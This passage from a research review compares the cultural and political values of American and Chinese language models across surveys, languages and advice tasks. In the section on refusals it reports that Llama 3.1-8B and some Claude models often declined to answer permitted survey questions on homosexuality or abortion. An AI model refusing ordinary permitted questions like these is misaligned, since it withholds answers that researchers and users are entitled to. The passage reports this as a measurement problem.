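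The two non-American models were therefore less Western on most measures, but every correlation was still positive. A lower correlation doesn't necessarily mean that a model's values are closer to those of China or any other country, because a model that answers erratically would probably also match rich democracies less well. Qwen is the only Chinese model in the study, so the results can't show whether a difference comes from being built in China or from being built by Alibaba.

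### Separating language from origin

Another problem with Negru and colleagues' main comparison is that each model answered in its "native" language. If language alone changes a model's answers, an American model asked in English and a Chinese model asked in Chinese will answer differently even if the models are otherwise identical.

*Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (Lu, Song and Zhang, 2025) found that GPT gave more interdependent answers in Chinese than in English, putting more weight on relationships and groups, and reasoned more from context. ERNIE showed the same shift. MIT Sloan's summary describes one task in which the models chose between pairs of overlapping circles to represent relationships with family, friends or colleagues, with more overlap meaning more interdependence.

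Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, dispute this. They ran similar tasks with more questions on four American and four Chinese models, testing each in both languages, and found no overall effect of language or origin in any of their four main experiments. A few models did shift on particular tasks. Sun and Wang could not replicate the earlier study exactly because Lu and colleagues had not released their questions. In one experiment they also told every model to answer as an "average Chinese person", which could easily hide differences between models. Still, they tested the widest selection of models of any study using these psychological tasks, and their results count against the large gap between GPT-4 and ERNIE Bot.

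In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) varied both country of origin and language, using models from one American and one Chinese company. They gave eight tasks to GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5, with separate image models for the drawing tasks, and ran each combination 100 times. The difference between the American and Chinese models matched the human difference on seven of 18 measures, ran the opposite way on nine and was absent on two. For example, East Asians tend to put more objects into a landscape drawing than North Americans do, but the American image model drew more than the Chinese one. Language did little better, with eight matches, seven reversals and three null results. The models clearly differ, but on these tasks their differences don't follow the human pattern.

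On values surveys, the effect of language is easier to see, and Haslett and colleagues found it much larger than the effect of origin. In their draft, Han and Liu used the existing English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese versions of the WVS, so the models saw the wording that interviewers used in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. They asked each model every question 300 times in each language and compared the full spread of answers. On most questions, a model's answers in different languages overlapped heavily. On a minority, they differed a good deal, and more between English and Chinese than between the two forms of Chinese.

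They also placed people and models on a common scale of ideology. Within each language, the four American and Chinese models were fairly close together, and the human respondents stood apart from all of them. So switching to Chinese changes a model's answers without making them match those of Chinese people. Durmus and colleagues similarly found earlier that translating the questions left their model's answers closer to those of Americans than to those of Russians.

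### Political questions

The best evidence that origin matters comes from politics. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) had two American and two Chinese models write letters, reports, plots and other texts about 60 political issues taken from American and Chinese news. They gave each model 36,000 prompts, half in English and half in Chinese. After checking Gemini 2.5 Flash's classifications against human ones, they used it to classify each text as supportive, neutral or critical.

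The table subtracts the percentage of critical texts from the percentage of supportive ones, so a positive number means that support outweighed criticism.

| Model | US issues, in English | US issues, in Chinese | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.6 | 19.0 | −22.2 | 13.4 |
| Llama-3.3 | 3.1 | 8.0 | −27.8 | −10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −5.5 | −13.6 | −18.0 | 23.2 |
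| Qwen-3 | −5.8 | −16.1 | −14.3 | 28.2 |

In both languages, the two Chinese models were more favourable on China issues than either American model, and less favourable on US issues. Four models is a small sample, but no other study here separates the two countries' models as clearly while holding language constant.

On China issues, though, language had a larger effect than origin. Switching from English to Chinese moved GPT-4o-mini by about 36 points, while the widest gap between an American and a Chinese model in English was 13.5 points. On Xi Jinping's approach to governance, for example, GPT-4o-mini wrote mostly neutral texts in English but mostly supportive ones in Chinese. On US issues, origin usually mattered more. Across all 60 issues, language had a somewhat larger effect than origin (an average divergence of 0.066 compared with 0.056).

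The two groups of issues overlap somewhat, since the "US" issues come from Chinese news about the United States and include the role of giant pandas in diplomacy. Lim and Röttger also had no human respondents, so their results show which country a model's texts favour, not whether its opinions resemble those of that country's people. They treat their findings on origin as descriptive because they couldn't separate the effect of origin from that of differences in training data.

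*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), an earlier study, also supports this view. Researchers asked a range of models to describe well-known political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. The moral judgements in the descriptions differed between models from different regions and between languages. Chinese models aimed at international users also differed from those aimed at domestic users, which supports Negru and colleagues' suggestion about DeepSeek. PsyPost reports that models from Arabic-speaking countries had a distinct pattern, often favouring figures associated with free markets while differing from Western models on social issues. This is rare evidence about models from outside the United States and China, but it concerns judgements of politicians rather than answers to a values survey.

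### Different from each other, but closer to the West

These results are compatible with the Western lean, because "Chinese models have Chinese values" can mean two things. The relative claim is that Chinese models differ from American models in the same direction that Chinese people differ from Americans. The absolute claim is that Chinese models are closer to Chinese people than to Americans. Suppose, using invented figures, that Americans average 40 on some scale and Chinese people 80, while an American model scores 20 and a Chinese model 35. The relative claim is true because the Chinese model scores higher than the American one. The absolute claim is false because 35 is closer to 40 than to 80.

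Studies based on Hofstede's dimensions can at best support the relative claim, because the arbitrary constant makes distances from national scores unreliable. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) found that most of eight models, two of them DeepSeek's, were closest to the United States by default. Because those distances are unreliable, this finding is only weak evidence against the absolute claim.

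The WVS studies are better evidence on both claims. They show fairly well that Chinese models are closer to Americans than to Chinese people, at least on the ethical questions that Haslett and colleagues used. The relative claim has weaker support. Haslett and colleagues found a small shift in the expected direction, Qwen was less Western than the American models in Zhou and colleagues' study, and the debate statements mostly point the same way. But Hu and colleagues found at least as many reversals as matches, and Sun and Wang found no overall difference. The effect of origin on general values is probably small and varies a lot from company to company.

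It is also plausible that a model's origin matters more for politics that the Chinese state cares about than for private morality. The political half of this is reasonably well supported, since Lim and Röttger found consistent differences on subjects such as Tibet and the treatment of Uyghurs. Han and Liu also offer a hint, since their four models disagreed most about whether free elections are an essential characteristic of democracy.

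The comparison between politics and private morality is much less reliable, because the political results come from texts about news issues and the moral results come from ratings of how justifiable divorce or homosexuality is. This difference in task could explain part of the gap. A better test would ask the same models political and moral survey questions in both languages. Even then, researchers could not compare all the political answers with Chinese opinion, because the WVS's Chinese data is incomplete.

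## The view that survey answers cannot yet settle the question

The two previous views both treat a model's survey answers as a measurement of the model. Critics doubt that the measurement is reliable enough. If the answers change a lot depending on how researchers ask, the prompt may create an apparent gap between a Chinese and an American model, or noise may hide a real one.

### Stability, prediction and steering

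*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that survey studies rest on three assumptions: that a model's answers stay stable when the format changes, that its answers on a few subjects predict its answers on others, and that a prompt can make it answer like people from a given culture. The paper tests them on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Large.

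To test stability, they took 180 four-option questions from GlobalOpinionQA and changed only the layout, either reversing the order of the options or asking for the text of an option instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in their data. That is a small shift, only about a third of one step on a four-option scale. But differences between countries are small too, so researchers can't place a model precisely among the countries using one layout.

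The answer options that researchers offer can create a preference. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than lives in others, using questions that forced it to choose. Khan and colleagues also found unequal preferences when they offered four options with no midpoint, but when they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

To test whether a few dimensions predict the result from all six, they had the models answer Hofstede's survey as people from 65 countries and grouped the countries by their scores on all six dimensions. When they regrouped the countries using only a few dimensions, the new groups matched the original ones little better than chance. The same was true of Hofstede's human scores, so this is mainly a weakness of the six dimensions. The result weakens studies that infer a model's culture from individualism alone,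 and much less those that use a hundred or more WVS questions.

In the steering test, models answering as people from one of the 15 countries were on average 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries were from one another. With prompts optimised by software, they were 1.94 times as far. These ratios probably overstate the models' failure, because GlobalOpinionQA contains only national figures. The human answers must therefore be summaries of whole populations, which tend to lie close together. Even a real Brazilian might be further from the Brazilian average than that average is from Mexico's.

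Newer work also supports the doubt about steering. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) reports that every model, when asked about named societies, estimated less variation between them than surveys had measured. Alternative prompts didn't change this.

Khan and colleagues don't test the effect of origin, because four of their models are American and one is French. They say their results don't show that cultural evaluations are fundamentally invalid. They advise researchers to register their methods in advance and check whether small changes overturn a result.

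### Settings that reorder the models

Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, did include a Chinese model, Qwen, and the results show that an apparent effect of origin can depend on the test method. The study put 143 WVS questions to small versions of Qwen, Llama, Mistral and EuroLLM, a model for European languages. The models either gave only a number or reasoned first. Libovický either took the most likely next word at each step or, as Atari and colleagues had done, sampled many answers.

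The table shows each model's distance from Americans, measured as the average squared gap between the model's answers and the American averages on a scale from 0 to 1. For comparison, the United States and Britain are .009 apart, and Germany and Iran, the most distant pair of countries in the study, are .069 apart.

| Method | Llama 3 | Mistral | EuroLLM | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number only, most likely answer | .098 | .094 | .165 | .082 |
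| Number only, sampled answers | .073 | .041 | .059 | .074 |
| Reasoning first, most likely answer | .088 | .188 | .130 | .199 |
| Reasoning first, sampled answers | .059 | .022 | .125 | .062 |

Depending on the method, Mistral can look about as close to Americans as some Western countries are to each other, or more than twice as far from them as Germans are from Iranians. Qwen, the Chinese model, is the closest of the four to Americans in the first row and the furthest in the second and third, so a researcher who used only one method could report that it was either the most or the least similar to Americans.

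Sampling gave closer matches for every model, and Libovický recommends taking about 100 samples, having the model reason before it answers, and using more than one measure of similarity. A close match on averages can still mislead, because the models' answers to different questions were much more strongly correlated than people's. Even in its best-matching set-up, Mistral's pattern of correlations differed more from the American one than any two countries' patterns differed from each other.

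### Comparing noise with the differences between models

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, offer a way to measure the problem. They asked 12 models the ten cultural map questions: six American, one French, four Chinese (three sizes of Qwen2.5, and Yi-6B) and AceGPT, an Arabic-oriented model that Saudi and Chinese institutions built together. They used 30 versions of the prompt, with ten phrasings like those of Tao and colleagues, each in a neutral, a friendly and a combative tone. They also repeated one prompt ten times with different random seeds, which determine a model's random choices.

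For model $m$ and question $q$, they define the noise-to-signal ratio as

$$\text{NSR}(m,q) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}(m,q) + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}(m,q)}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}(q)}$$

Each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation. The numerator adds the variation in one model's answers across seeds to the variation across prompts. The denominator is the spread between the models' average answers. If the ratio is above 1, one answer isn't enough to reliably tell the model from the others. On the question about national priorities, for example, GPT-4o's answers varied by 0.42 across seeds and 1.14 across prompts, while the spread between models was 0.67, which gives a ratio of about 2.3. On homosexuality, GPT-4o chose 10 on the 10-point scale every time, so its ratio is 0.

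The ratio was above 1 in 49 (42%) of the 117 cases where Nguyen and Ahmad could compute it. Larger models weren't always more reliable. GPT-4o's ratio was above 1 on six of the ten questions, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini's was above 1 on two. Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, about as far as GPT-4o was from the average country in Tao and colleagues' study. One of the Qwen models moved the least, by 0.1. Because tone affects some models much more than others, a comparison made in one tone may not hold in another.

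Still, all ten models that answered enough questions to be placed on the map were in its self-expression half, including Yi and all three Qwen models. On average, the friendly and combative tones moved models further in that direction, so the neutral prompt wasn't causing the lean.

These two results are compatible because the ratio divides the variation in each model's answers by the spread between models. If models barely differ, the ratio rises, even when every model is far from most countries. In an invented example, 12 models all rate the justifiability of homosexuality between 8 and 9, with a spread of 0.4, and each model's answers vary by 0.6. The ratio is 1.5, so ranking the models would be pointless. But the actual Chinese average on this question is 2.3, and noise of 0.6 is too small to explain a gap of about six points. A high ratio therefore weakens rankings of models by origin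 much more than the finding that models share a lean.

The positions Nguyen and Ahmad publish show that an apparent national difference can depend on just two models. On the self-expression axis, the four Chinese models average 2.8 and the five American models with published positions average 3.0. On the traditional–secular axis, the Chinese models average 1.9 and the American ones about 0. This second gap resembles an effect of origin, since Chinese people are also on the secular side of the map, but it comes entirely from the two smallest Qwen models, at 3.8 and 4.0. The largest Qwen model and Yi average about 0, the same as the American models.

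The study is limited because all its prompts were in English, and several other studies found that language changes answers more than origin does. Also, nine of its 12 models are small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The three large ones are all American, so any difference between countries could also be due to size.

### When models refuse to answer

Two of the models Nguyen and Ahmad tested have no position because they left questions unanswered. Llama 3.1-8B refused to rate homosexuality or abortion under all 30 prompts. AceGPT never gave a usable answer about national pride under any of them, and often failed on other questions. When Nguyen and Ahmad filled in the middle of the scale for national pride, AceGPT was nearest to countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe, and no Middle Eastern country was nearby. They don't endorse this position because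 it depends on an answer the model never gave.

AceGPT's lack of usable answers leaves the question about Arabic-oriented models open. The missing answers may not be refusals in the usual sense. AceGPT gave a usable answer to the question about happiness, hardly a sensitive subject, under only six of the 30 prompts. Nguyen and Ahmad count an answer as a refusal if their software couldn't read it, so a small model's trouble with the required format is at least part of the explanation.

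Real refusals are a problem because they aren't random. Models are most likely to refuse questions about subjects such as homosexuality and abortion, on which countries differ most. Haslett and colleagues lost five of their 20 models to refusals. Refusals also vary by company. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) used a European survey and found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to give a valid answer about 20% of the time, compared with less than 2% for two DeepSeek models.

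Researchers can drop every question that any model refuses, but this removes some of the most informative ones. They can instead score each model on the questions it answers, but then the models are compared on different questions. Rewording a refused question can add noise. Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT refused the original question about God's importance. The new wording made this the noisiest of the ten questions, and its median ratio fell from 1.45 to 0.95 when they returned to the original.

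### Differences within countries

Most studies compare models with national averages, which leave out the variation in values within each country. Wightman and colleagues, at Ghent University, compared models with individuals instead. They used 47 questions from the European Social Survey, which interviewed 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024. They tested ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, counting one Mistral model twice because they ran it at two reasoning settings.

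They scored how close each respondent's answers were to each model's, then tested how well the respondent's country and personal characteristics predicted that score. Country alone explained between 7.3% and 27.8% of the variation, depending on the model. Fifteen personal characteristics, including education, income, occupation and religion, together explained about as much or less. Country and personal characteristics combined explained between 27.8% and 42.8%, leaving more than half of the variation unexplained for every model.

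Nationality therefore matters, but a statement such as "the model is close to Swedes" leaves out other differences between people. The models were closer to people with more education and money, and further from religious people, especially Muslims. These differences didn't explain the gaps between countries, which hardly shrank when Wightman and colleagues reweighted each national sample to have a similar social make-up. But on a narrower set of 21 questions about basic personal values, country mattered much less for the GPT and DeepSeek models and for one of the two Mistral models. How much nationality seems to matter depends on whether "values" includes opinions on subjects such as climate change and gay rights.

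A high similarity score can also mislead. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large had the highest overall scores, but they tended to choose the middle of the scale, and a model that does this is never very far from anyone's answers, whatever its values.

### Survey answers and advice

A model that rates family duty as unimportant in a survey might still tell a user to look after their parents. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) studied advice directly by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash about ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage. The prompts covered users from ten countries and were written in English or the local language, with and without the country's name. Two other language models rated the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), and Jeripity Venkata compared the ratings with WVS answers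 from each country.

The advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points. Japan was the only country where the advice was less individualist than the survey answers, by 0.43 points. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to old stereotypes of Japan as a group-minded society.

The size of these gaps isn't reliable. Jeripity Venkata rescaled the national averages to run from 1 to 5, which put Nigeria at exactly 1 and Japan at exactly 5 on attitudes to divorce. A real average can reach the end of a scale only if everyone gives the same answer, so the rescaling probably stretched the differences between countries. Japan scores 5 on four of the ten dilemmas. On those four, no advice could count as too individualist for Japan, so the scoring itself produces part of the Japanese result.

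The raw ratings are more convincing. With English prompts that named the country, advice to Japanese, Chinese and Mexican users averaged 3.50 for each group, while advice to Germans averaged 4.40. The models did treat Japanese users as less individualist than Germans, though the rating models also had each user's country, and the same stereotype may have influenced their ratings. All three models that gave advice are American, so the study can't show whether a Chinese model would advise differently.

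In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave five American and five Chinese models a 40-item values questionnaire, then had them choose between courses of action in 3,000 situations taken from Reddit posts. Each action expressed one of ten values, such as security, tradition or benevolence. Across the ten values, the models' questionnaire scores and choices correlated at only .32. The correlation for 47 American participants was .41, so people's stated values don't predict their choices very well either. Rewording also changed the models' questionnaire scores more than their choices.

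Every pair of models correlated at .99 or higher in their choices, whatever their origin, but the American participants' average choices also correlated with the models' at .99. With agreement this close, the task can't show whether origin affects values. GPT-4o and Qwen wrote the actions, and those expressing benevolence may simply have been better advice than those expressing power. The study had no Chinese participants, so Huang and colleagues can't show whether the shared pattern is Western or just common sense.

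### The defenders' reply

Researchers who rely on the surveys can answer that they don't depend on a single prompt. Tao and colleagues, for example, averaged over ten wordings. If wordings affect answers independently, averaging ten cuts the noise by a factor of about three (the square root of ten), so GPT-4o's variation of 1.14 on national priorities would fall to about 0.36. The noise-to-signal ratio describes single answers, so it overstates the problem for studies that average. But Tao and colleagues' wordings all had the same neutral tone, so averaging them couldn't remove the effect of tone.

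Their better argument is that different surveys and scores give similar results. Models come out closer to rich Western countries whether researchers use correlations over hundreds of WVS questions, comparisons of whole distributions or distances on the cultural map. Wightman and colleagues found the same pattern within Europe, using a survey that earlier studies had rarely used. The models were closest to people in Scandinavia and central Europe and furthest from those in some Balkan and Baltic countries, with similar results for American, French and Chinese models. If these results were random noise, the models would be scattered around the map instead of all shifted in one direction.

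A bias shared by all models could still shift their answers in the same direction. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) describes work in which Meyer and colleagues gave 29 psychological questionnaires to 56 models. People who agree with a statement usually disagree with its opposite, so their scores on the two are strongly negatively correlated. The models' scores were strongly positively correlated, which suggests that models often agree with a statement regardless of its content.

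This sort of bias probably doesn't explain the Western lean. In Haslett and colleagues' study, a habit of choosing high numbers would have raised the models' ratings of both homosexuality and beating children, but the models rated only homosexuality higher than Chinese people did.

These replies give weaker support to claims about origin, because the differences are small and a shift in tone or sampling can have a larger effect. Results from Didenko and colleagues are somewhat encouraging. They gave 20 models, including American, Chinese, French and Russian ones, 224 short scenarios based on the two axes of the cultural map. Changing the topic, the model's role, the language or the randomness setting sometimes moved scores by more than 20% of the scale, but the order of the models stayed far more consistent than chance would produce.

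A stable order may not reflect values, though. Didenko and colleagues always presented the two options in the same sequence, and where they could classify the options automatically, the secular or self-expressive one came second 91.5% of the time. A model with a habit of picking the second option would look secular and self-expressive under every condition. They plan to repeat the test with the options reversed. They also have no human answers to the scenarios, so they can't tell from the scores which country's people a model resembles.
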